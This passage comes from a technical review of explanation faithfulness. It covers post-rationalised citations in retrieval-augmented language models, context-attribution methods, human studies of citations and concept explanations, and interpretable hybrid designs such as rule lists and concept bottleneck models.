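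An earlier version of the program also distorted the results by changing the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be using its memory. Correcting this lowered the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Entity substitution is common in research on memory, so other published rates may be too high for the same reason.

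Some models flag the false fact. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the 14-billion Qwen model gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. It flagged the fact in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, while the other five models together did so six times. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because the model reports the planted number. Excluding them would raise that model's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither figure describes these answers well, since they show the reader something of both the passage and the model's memory. Stronger models will probably flag false facts more often, which would make the method harder to apply to them.

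Three people who had not written the paper checked 120 answers from the same model without seeing the program's labels. When they reached a majority verdict, it matched the program's label in 82.8% of cases. Most of the disagreements involved answers that repeated the false number while objecting to it.

The method works only for numbers that appear in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers in the main set contained such a number, but only 17% to 22% did in two other sets that asked for longer explanations or lists. The method left between 19% and 24% of the cases undecided. The label also applies only to the number. In the *Smokey and the Bandit* answer, the year came from memory, but the actor's name, which the question asked for, could have come from the passages.

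### Why checking for support doesn't help

Developers usually test citations with an entailment model, a smaller network that checks whether a passage supports a claim. In ordinary use, this test cannot detect a post-rationalised citation, which a model attaches to an answer it produced from memory. If a model gives the date 1977 and cites a passage containing that date, the passage supports the claim whether the model took the date from the passage or from memory.

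Abbas and colleagues tested this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the six models, an entailment model separated memory claims from passage claims with an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. Three other entailment models did not do reliably better. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the nature of the citations, not from a weak checker.

Their experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The checker read the edited passages, and none of those agreed with a claim from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A program that searched for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models failed because of their own weakness at detecting contradictory numbers. The argument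 about ordinary use still holds, but it rests on logic and not on this result. An unedited passage contains the number whether the claim came from memory or from the passage, so even a perfect checker couldn't tell the two apart.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers have developed many context-attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an answer. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims, including the entailment check. The results depended mostly on what a method measures:

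| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| How much less likely the claim becomes when one passage is removed | 0.61 |
| How much all the passages together change the likelihood of the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| How much they change the model's prediction at the disputed number | 0.79 |

The most common approach is to remove a passage and measure how much the likelihood of the claim changes. If all five passages give 1977 as the year of the film, a model that relies on them can still get the year from the other four, and a model that relies on memory doesn't need any of them. The likelihood barely changes in either case, so the test can't tell the two apart. ContextCite, a well-known method that removes many random combinations of text, had an AUC of 0.507 in a test on only one model, where 0.5 is chance.

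The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the number itself. One simple version is

change = log P(1977 | question and passages) − log P(1977 | question)

with natural logarithms. Suppose the passages raise the probability of 1977 from 0.02 to 0.95. The change is 3.9, so the model probably needed them. If the probability was already 0.80, the change is only 0.17, and the model could have managed without them. Averaging over a whole sentence dilutes this signal, because most of the other words say little about where the year came from. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance.

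Even the best signal measures whether the model could produce a number from memory, which doesn't show whether it used that memory in its answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but after the edit it still followed the passages for 191 of these. Among claims whose number it could produce from memory, the AUC fell to 0.65. In practice, a detector also isn't told in advance which number is suspect. When the program had to scan every number in the answer, the AUC for this model dropped from 0.760 to 0.668.

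Whether to show the reader a warning depends on how many warnings would be right. Suppose that missing a memory claim is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, and that a share *p* of the flagged claims really came from memory. Each flag then gains *pc* on average and costs 1 − *p*, so flagging pays only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong flag is as bad as a missed memory claim, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. None of the six models exceeded 45%, because memory claims are fairly rare. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a wrong flag, a quarter is enough. With that weighting, flagging reduced the total harm from mistakes by 32% for the largest model but by little or nothing for the others.

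Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested whether four open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, reply by comparing their answer with the document. After a model had answered, the researchers removed the document from its working state or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, and only then asked about the source. The reply never changed, although the models could quote the replacement. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that also gave Paris didn't lead it to credit the document. This is more encouraging than the planting experiments, where a few matching words were enough to move a citation. It rules out this kind of comparison as a source of error, but the models' reports could still be wrong for other reasons.

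### Commercial systems

The evidence on whether citations are faithful comes mostly from small open models. Abbas and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, Khan and Bhuyan used models with 7 billion, and van Dort and Heuss studied one with 8 billion. Command R+ is larger, but it dates from 2024. There seem to be no comparable measurements of current commercial systems. The increase with model size within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might answer from memory more often, but it is a weak basis for predictions about models many times larger. Jeripity Venkata tested commercial models with false documents, as did Luo and colleagues, but neither study examined whether the models' claims came from the passages they cited.

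Researchers have measured whether the sources cited by commercial systems support the claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate, compared with 58% to 62% for Perplexity and Copilot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation, with figures from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Because a citation that doesn't support its claim can't be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, these numbers set an upper limit on faithfulness, but no lower limit.

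Logs give some indirect evidence of how often models answer from memory. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 24% of GPT-4o's answers in search mode and 34% of Gemini's involved no visit to a relevant website. Those answers presumably came from memory, although the paper suggests that GPT-4o's logs may be incomplete. Gemini gave no citation in 92% of its answers, so readers of those answers had no source to check.

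Memory can also influence which documents a system reads. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked the web pages that AI agents tried to open during financial research. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of these pages were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches, so it must have recalled the addresses. Going straight to a regulator's website is often sensible, but addresses from memory failed more often, partly because some didn't exist. Even faithful citations in the resulting report would not show that the model's memory had helped choose the evidence.

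Testing commercial models for post-rationalised citations should be feasible. The best detection signals need word probabilities that many companies don't reveal, but value substitution only requires asking the question again with edited passages, which anyone who can supply their own documents to a model could do. Value substitution is harder with products that search the live web, because only the operator can change what the model reads.

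### What an unfaithful citation still offers

If a reliable encyclopedia gives 1977 as the release year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, that is good evidence for the year, however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage that agrees with a claim it didn't produce lacks "confirmatory power". Similarly, the value of a proof that Lean has checked doesn't depend on how the network found it. Even an unfaithful citation gives the reader a place to check the claim, which an uncited answer from memory doesn't.

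The check is weaker, though, if the model chose the passage because it agreed with the model's memory. Suppose two of five retrieved passages date a battle to 1415 and three date it to 1416. If the model's memory has 1415, the model may cite one of the two, and a reader who opens only that passage won't see the three that give 1416. The agreement may also add little evidence if the passage and the model's memory both come from the same encyclopedia article.

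Faithfulness matters most to people who plan to change the documents. A hospital may replace an outdated dosing guideline and expect the assistant's answers to change with it. If the model learned the old dose in training, it could still state that dose while citing the new guideline, and a nurse would notice the error only by opening the guideline. Before relying on the system, the hospital could change the dose in a test copy of the guideline, ask the same questions again and check which dose the assistant gives.

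## Whether people can use the explanations

The hospital's test works because a dose is a single number and a nurse knows what it should be. Explanations are often harder to use. Even a faithful explanation may be too long or too technical to help, and testing whether it helps requires experiments with people.

Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a system will do, notice when it is wrong, or correct it, but they have studied these uses unevenly. Studies of concept models provide a little evidence on prediction and more on correction, though a program that simulates a perfect user makes most of the corrections. For cited answers, most studies measure how much people trust an answer, and few test whether people notice errors.

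### Five concepts out of 300

Suppose a linear formula adds up 300 concept scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight. For one photograph, the score for "tern" might be:

| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cap | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Forked tail | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pointed wings | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Red bill | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| White breast | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
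| Each of the other 295 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 8.00 |

Anyone can read all the weights and redo the sum. But a display of the top five concepts covers only 2.1 of the 8 points, or 26%. It would have to list 220 concepts to cover 80% of the score.

The top five concepts can even favour the wrong species. If the same five concepts contribute 1.6 to "gull" and the other 295 contribute 6.6, "gull" scores 8.2 and "tern" scores 8.0. Someone who saw only the five concepts would predict a tern.

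### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. A program then calculated from their marks which of four classes the explanation favoured. Another group got no concepts and predicted the model's answer from example pictures of each class.

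| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The concepts gave almost no advantage over the example pictures. With about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

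A concept bottleneck model identifies the concepts itself, but a user who wants to check its list has to do the same task as these participants. When given 32 concepts, they missed more than 40% of the ones present. Even at their fastest pace, about 1.4 seconds per concept, checking 220 concepts would take more than five minutes per photograph.

Participants also chose between shorter explanations and longer ones that matched more of the model's predictions. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, although they think developers looking for faults might accept more. The standard bird model has 112 concepts, far above that limit, and Steerling-8B can reach the limit with the named concepts it uses for a single word.

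### Understanding the names and numbers

A short list is no use if people don't recognise the concepts on it. Madsen and colleagues tested the names in Steerling-8B's concept library, which a language model had written. For each concept they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "goalkeeper" makes up one word in 1,000 in passages labelled "football" and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

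In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the names. They suggested names and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between concepts, was 0.43, so more than half of the variation came from disagreement between raters or from chance.

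In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written the names. The library's names averaged 3.98, names by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the language model can name a group of words at least as well as a person. But 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library, and the developers say that the study does not validate each concept and that some concepts need expert knowledge. The word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's behaviour, and nobody in the study predicted, checked or corrected anything it did.

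Numbers can confuse people too. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), eight chatbot users saw designs that showed a confidence percentage with an answer. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader could misunderstand a concept score of 0.83 in a similar way.

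### Corrections by a program that knows the truth

The "human intervention" reported in papers on concept models often involves no human. Koh and colleagues used a program that looked up the true value of each concept, and they acknowledged the need for more careful human studies. Several papers from 2026 still simulate the user.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model classifies an image from a written description. To simulate a correction, a program added the top concept of the correct class to the description. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the program had to know the correct class to choose the concept, and a person who needs the classifier would not know it.

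*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its corrections from concept labels, which is more realistic. Raising the scores of the concepts that were present increased accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.46% to 83.16%. This fixed 60.67% of the errors but made 9.92% of the correct answers wrong, so even a user who knew the concepts perfectly would sometimes introduce errors. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests corrections only on wrong answers, so its simulated user also knows which answers are wrong.

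These experiments show how a model responds to ideal corrections. A real user first has to suspect that an answer is wrong, then find the faulty concept in a long list and judge its true value.

### Corrections by doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first studies of people working with concept bottleneck models, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. They saw the model's diagnosis and its predictions for 22 concepts, each of which they could change with a slider. The model's diagnosis was right for 70% of the images.

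Seven of the doctors used the sliders. They made 93 changes, and only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. These seven were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%. The study therefore found no sign of a benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Fewer than half of the changes switched a concept between present and absent. The doctors seem to have made many of the others just to see how the model would react, which simulated users don't do.

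The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the 32 images where they changed something and 81.8% of the other 88. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower rate as better-judged trust because it is closer to the model's accuracy. But the doctors may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Agreeing with a model 70% of the time is also useful only if the model is right in those cases.

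In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some players had a less accurate model, trained on cards with a different design for aces and sevens. The table shows how often players made the best move according to a strategy guide. It leaves out the groups that also saw heat maps.

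| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Without any suggestions, players scored 74.4%. Showing the concepts helped, but the result was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test. Changing the concepts made no significant difference overall. The groups averaged 13 people, and only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so, so the last two rows are especially uncertain.

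People's changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but only the less accurate blackjack model gave better answers as a result. The other two models' answers mostly got worse. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than people do. Leakage could also have this effect, as could correcting only two or three concepts and leaving other errors in place.

Corrections by real users can work in other settings. Furby and colleagues cite a study of a document recommender in which users edited concept values and made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. Those users presumably knew what they wanted to read, whereas a doctor may be unsure whether a patch of skin counts as a "plaque".

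Asking people whether an explanation helped can't replace measuring what they do with it. Blackjack players who saw only the accurate model's suggestions, without any explanation, still rated its explanations 0.74 out of 1 on average, the same as some groups that saw the concepts.

### Citations and trust

People tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, even bad ones. In a preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-written answers from Google on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Links increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

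Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people discount bad citations somewhat. They asked 303 people to put their own questions to a chatbot whose answers included zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, though five had no more effect than one. Random citations raised it less, perhaps because a link to an unrelated subject is easier to spot than an invented link on the right subject.

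Participants could see a citation's web address by pointing at it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). They trusted those answers less, either because of what they saw or because they were already suspicious. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students still clicked on only about 12% of references for ChatGPT, which had the highest rate, and their satisfaction with most of the systems was above 4 out of 5.

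Irrelevant citations may also help an answer win a comparison. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users voted about 12,000 times on which of two chatbot answers they preferred. In a statistical model of the votes, citations that supported their claims scored 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, where a positive score means that a feature is associated with winning. The researchers checked the citations in only about 800 conversations, and the result is a correlation, so something else about those answers may have attracted the votes.

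Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citation count, relative to its rival's, made it 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

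### Noticing wrong answers

Higher trust is harmful only if it leads people to accept errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The assistant gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

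| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted wrong answers even when they came without explanations or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases.

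This is more encouraging than the trust experiments, but the sources were real and mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. A page that repeated the error would not help. Explanations also sometimes exposed mistakes by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People did better on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this.

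Users may not consider that a model could have answered from memory and added the source afterwards. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* thought a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". None of these experiments compared citations to sources the model had used with citations added afterwards. A future study could show people correct answers with both kinds of citation and ask them to predict what the system will answer after someone changes the cited document.

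## Designs that keep the explanation exact, and their costs

Some designs make part of the explanation true by construction, so nobody has to test it case by case. The tradeoff is that they explain fewer cases or get more cases wrong.

### Rules first, black box second

The simplest design of this kind first checks each case against a short list of readable rules. If a rule applies, it determines the output, and otherwise the case goes to a black box, such as a neural network or hundreds of combined decision trees. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares this to a hospital where residents treat patients with textbook symptoms and call in experienced doctors for the rest.

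Suppose the rules decide 700 of 1,000 cases. They fully explain those 700 answers, because the black box played no part in them. The other 300 have no explanation, and the user can tell which they are because the program shows no rule for them. A model with a side channel might also base 700 of 1,000 answers on its concepts alone, but the user couldn't tell which ones, since its display would look the same for all 1,000.

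Wang calls the 70% the model's transparency. It is a kind of coverage that counts cases, whereas the measure for Steerling-8B divides up single answers. To choose the rules, Wang's program minimises

error + θ₁ · (number of rules) − θ₂ · coverage

If θ₂ is 0.1, ten more percentage points of coverage are worth one point of accuracy. Wang then looked for the highest coverage that cost no accuracy compared with the black box alone:

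| Task | Accuracy of the black box | Coverage at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Delinquency, from a survey of young people | 90–91% | 61–82% |
| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Positive or negative Yelp review | 76% | 43% |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 64% | 10–26% |

The ranges come from trying three types of black box. No model needed more than five rules. Wang seems to have picked the best models by their test results, which would make the figures somewhat optimistic. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, chose their models using separate data and still reached about 70% coverage on two census tasks with no loss of accuracy.

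Ferry and colleagues also made coverage easier to control. With Wang's method, two runs with the same settings can produce very different coverage, and on one census task it jumped from zero to half when θ₂ rose slightly. Ferry and colleagues let the user set a minimum, and their methods search for the best list of rules that meets it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out in a survey of the field that one of their two methods reverses the usual order of training. That method finds the rules first, then trains a black box that specialises in the remaining cases.

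Raising coverage lowers accuracy on some tasks. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) found that accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose when they predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon or whether police would frisk someone they had stopped. In Wang's study of medical crowdfunding, a model whose rules covered 82% of campaigns predicted failure with 77% accuracy, compared with 96% for a neural network alone. The comparison is a little unfair because the rules used only what was known at launch, while the network also used data from the first week of donations. If the network kept its usual accuracy on the other 18%, the rules were right about 73% of the time on the campaigns they covered.

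An exact explanation can also make little sense. As printed, one of the crowdfunding rules predicts failure for every campaign launched before the 18th of a month. The program does use that rule, but the launch date is unlikely to be why a campaign fails. The Yelp model looks for positive words first and negative words second, so it would label "the food wasn't good" positive because the sentence contains "good".

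### Are the unexplained cases the hard ones?

One objection is that the rules cover the easy cases and leave out the ones where people most want an explanation. Wang's results support this. On the delinquency survey, accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then dropped quickly, and Wang describes the remaining 30% as "much harder" to capture with rules. Wang and Lin also built a version that replaces the rules with a weighted sum and deliberately sends borderline cases to the black box. In one example, the sum predicts whether other readers found a review of a doctor useful. Above 0.82 the answer is yes, below 0.16 it is no, and anything in between goes to the black box.

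Overall accuracy can make a system like this look better than it is. Suppose the rules get 35 of their 700 cases wrong and the black box gets 75 of its 300 wrong. The system is then 89% accurate, but 75 of its 110 mistakes come without an explanation.

"Hard" needs some qualification, though. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use a tree of yes-or-no questions in place of a list of rules. Each case ends up in a leaf, together with all the cases that gave the same answers. The tree hands a leaf to the black box only if, on the training data,

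black box's errors + λ · (cases in the leaf) < tree's errors

Suppose a leaf has 100 cases and λ is 0.1. If the tree gets 40 wrong and the black box gets 38 wrong, the leaf stays with the tree, because 38 plus the penalty of 10 is more than 40. If the black box gets only 5 wrong, the leaf goes to the black box. Cases that neither model can predict therefore keep their explanation, though the predictions it explains are often wrong. The black box gets the cases where it has found a pattern that the tree missed, which are the cases where people would learn the most from an explanation.

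What the rules predict matters as well. In Wang and Lin's census example, the rules covered 71.6% of people, and accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. But both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the black box. Ferry and colleagues give an example that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will reoffend:

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
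2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
4. Anyone else: ask the black box.

This model covered 42.7% of defendants and was right 68.1% of the time, more often than the black box alone. A defendant over 30 may get an exact explanation for a prediction of good behaviour but never for a prediction of reoffending. Defendants under 24 never get an exact explanation for either prediction.

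In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps as the difference in coverage between the most and least covered groups. They trained thousands of models with four methods on three datasets, and in several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points. It was usually widest when the rules covered 25% to 75% of cases. With Wang's method, African-American defendants in the Florida data generally had lower coverage than other groups. Equally accurate models also covered different individuals, so whether someone got an explanation could depend on small chance differences in training.

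When Jabbar Zare and colleagues rejected any list of rules whose gap between groups exceeded 5 points in training, the gaps on new data shrank considerably and accuracy barely changed, but the disagreement about individuals remained.

The objection is therefore largely right, but the design still has a practical advantage over a side channel, because it identifies the cases it can't explain. Ferry and colleagues suggest that people could certify the rules once and have a committee of experts review the black box's decisions. If the rules covered 70% of 1,000 cases, the committee would review the other 300. It would have to judge them on their merits, since there would be no reasons from the black box to check.

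### Bottlenecks with less room for leakage

Rules need inputs that already mean something to a person, such as age or income. Wang and Lin say their models are not designed for raw images. For photographs, a network has to detect concepts first, and the designer can try to limit how much extra information leaks through the concept scores.

**Hard scores** carry less information than soft ones, but they can still carry a lot. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. If training rewards the network for predicting the correct species, it could learn to give wrong answers about some concepts to encode the species.

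**Independent training** removes that reward, because neither half of the model can adapt to the other. With both restrictions, leakage was close to zero in the tests by Parisini and colleagues. But the network may still infer a bird's leg colour from the rest of its body, and rounding treats a concept with 51% probability the same as one with 99%.

**Autoregressive concepts**, which Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022, help with concepts that tend to occur together. The model predicts them one at a time, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

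P(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ | *x*) = P(*c*₁ | *x*) · P(*c*₂ | *x*, *c*₁) · P(*c*₃ | *x*, *c*₁, *c*₂)

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird that is either all black or all white. Separate predictions of 50% for black wings and 50% for a black tail would imply a 25% chance of black wings with a white tail. The autoregressive model instead predicts a black tail once it has predicted black wings. The yes-or-no values can then express the connection between wing and tail color, which soft scores might otherwise have to encode. Predicting the concepts in order takes more computation, and it doesn't add any concept missing from the list.

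**Averaging over random dropout** is meant to restore the uncertainty that rounding removes. Lockhart and colleagues run the concept network many times on the same image, switching off different units at random each time. They round each result to yes or no, then average them. If seven runs in ten give a yes, the score is 0.7. An image far from the boundary gets the same answer in every run, so the score no longer shows how far away it is.

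They tested this on artificial points and handwritten digits. The table shows how often the final answer was right, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Task | Hard | Hard, averaged | Soft, averaged | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is clear but says nothing about the answer | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Odd or even, with no examples of either concept | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| Uncertainty about the concept reveals the answer | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

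In the first two tasks, anything above 50% must come from leakage. Averaging the hard scores prevented this leakage, but averaging the soft scores did not. In the third task, averaging the hard scores recovered most of the useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as the benefit without the leakage, although a measure based on mutual information would count the improvement from 51.9% to 95.2% as leakage too. A designer who uses this method has to accept that some information beyond the concept gets through. The evidence doesn't extend to photographs or long lists of concepts.

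### The price of an incomplete list

All four restrictions reduce accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. The bird comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 7 of the 28 groups of attributes, where a group is something like wing colour or size. The stricter model, which was trained independently, was 47.61% accurate, against 73.31% for the leaky model. The stricter model's explanations are exact from the concept scores onwards, but more than half of them explain a wrong answer. This model still used soft scores, so rounding them might have reduced accuracy a little more.

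Espinosa Zarlenga also varied the number of concepts and found that models that limit leakage lost the most accuracy when the list was incomplete. In the original experiments by Koh and colleagues, independent training with all 112 attributes lowered accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points.

Schwartz and colleagues show that a designer can give up coverage instead. They put a decision tree after the hard concept scores and let it pass difficult birds to a black box that works directly from the photograph. With at most eight questions per bird, the tree explained 57% of cases, and the other 43% got no explanation in terms of concepts. The whole system was as accurate as a bottleneck model with soft scores and a second network of 60,000 parameters that nobody could follow.

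This can be done without a sophisticated training method. Across 15 other datasets, growing an ordinary tree and then choosing which leaves to hand over to the black box gave error rates within 0.6 percentage points, on average, of those from two methods that accounted for the black box from the start.

### Concept detectors as instruments

For the birds that the tree classifies, a user might see "black cap: yes; forked tail: yes; therefore tern". This explanation is exact from the concepts onwards, but it doesn't show how the network determined that the cap was black, and none of the restrictions above ensures that the network relied on the cap.

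One reply is that people accept the same limit in instruments such as the nurse's thermometer, as long as someone has calibrated them. A hospital could likewise check a bone-spur detector against radiologists' judgements on several hundred x-rays and report how often its results match theirs.

The comparison is good up to a point. A thermometer that is accurate at 36 °C and 40 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 38 °C, because its response changes smoothly with temperature. A network that reads two x-rays correctly may still misread a third. Engineers also know where and why a thermometer will fail. A mercury thermometer, for example, fails at about −39 °C because the mercury freezes. Nobody can specify in the same way when a bone-spur detector will fail, though a new scanner or a metal implant might cause errors.

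Small errors also add up. Suppose a tree asks eight questions with the concept error rates that Koh and colleagues measured, 3.1% on ordinary photographs and 6.9% with changed backgrounds. If the errors were independent, all eight answers would be right for

0.969⁸ ≈ 78% of ordinary photographs and 0.931⁸ ≈ 56% of the altered ones.

A single wrong answer sends the bird down the wrong branch, though it may still reach the right species.

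Calibration is a reasonable basis for relying on a concept score if experts can agree on the concept, the test images resemble those in use, and someone repeats the test when the camera or hospital changes. It doesn't help a person understand how the detector computes the score, and it gives little protection against errors on unusual images that the test left out.

### The designs compared

The table also includes remedies from earlier sections. It leaves out usability, which depends more on the length of the explanation than on the design.

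| Design | Condition secured | Condition left open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, black box second | Coverage and control for cases the rules decide | Coverage and control for the rest | 9% to 90% of cases unexplained in Wang's tests, even at no loss of accuracy |
| Tree over hard concepts, with a black box | Coverage and control for cases the tree decides | Meaning; coverage and control for the rest | 43% of birds unexplained |
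| Hard scores with independent training | Coverage and control, with little leakage | Meaning, especially on unfamiliar images | Low accuracy if concepts are missing |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | Coverage and control | Meaning | Slower predictions; low accuracy if concepts are missing |
| Hard scores averaged over dropout | Coverage and control, with less leakage in small tests | Meaning, since averages can carry extra information | Many runs per image |
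| Side channel with a penalty | Coverage in its weaker, measured form | Coverage of whatever still depends on unlabelled units | Small if the concepts nearly suffice, large otherwise |
| Orthogonalisation | A unique coefficient for each variable | Control, since changing the variable may have a different effect | Coefficients that depend on the dataset |
| Concept labels against reasoning shortcuts | Meaning in small, closed tasks | Meaning in open-ended ones | Labelling, sometimes of every concept |
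| Proof checking | Validity of the proof for the formal statement | Meaning, since the statement may not match the question | An expert has to read the statement |
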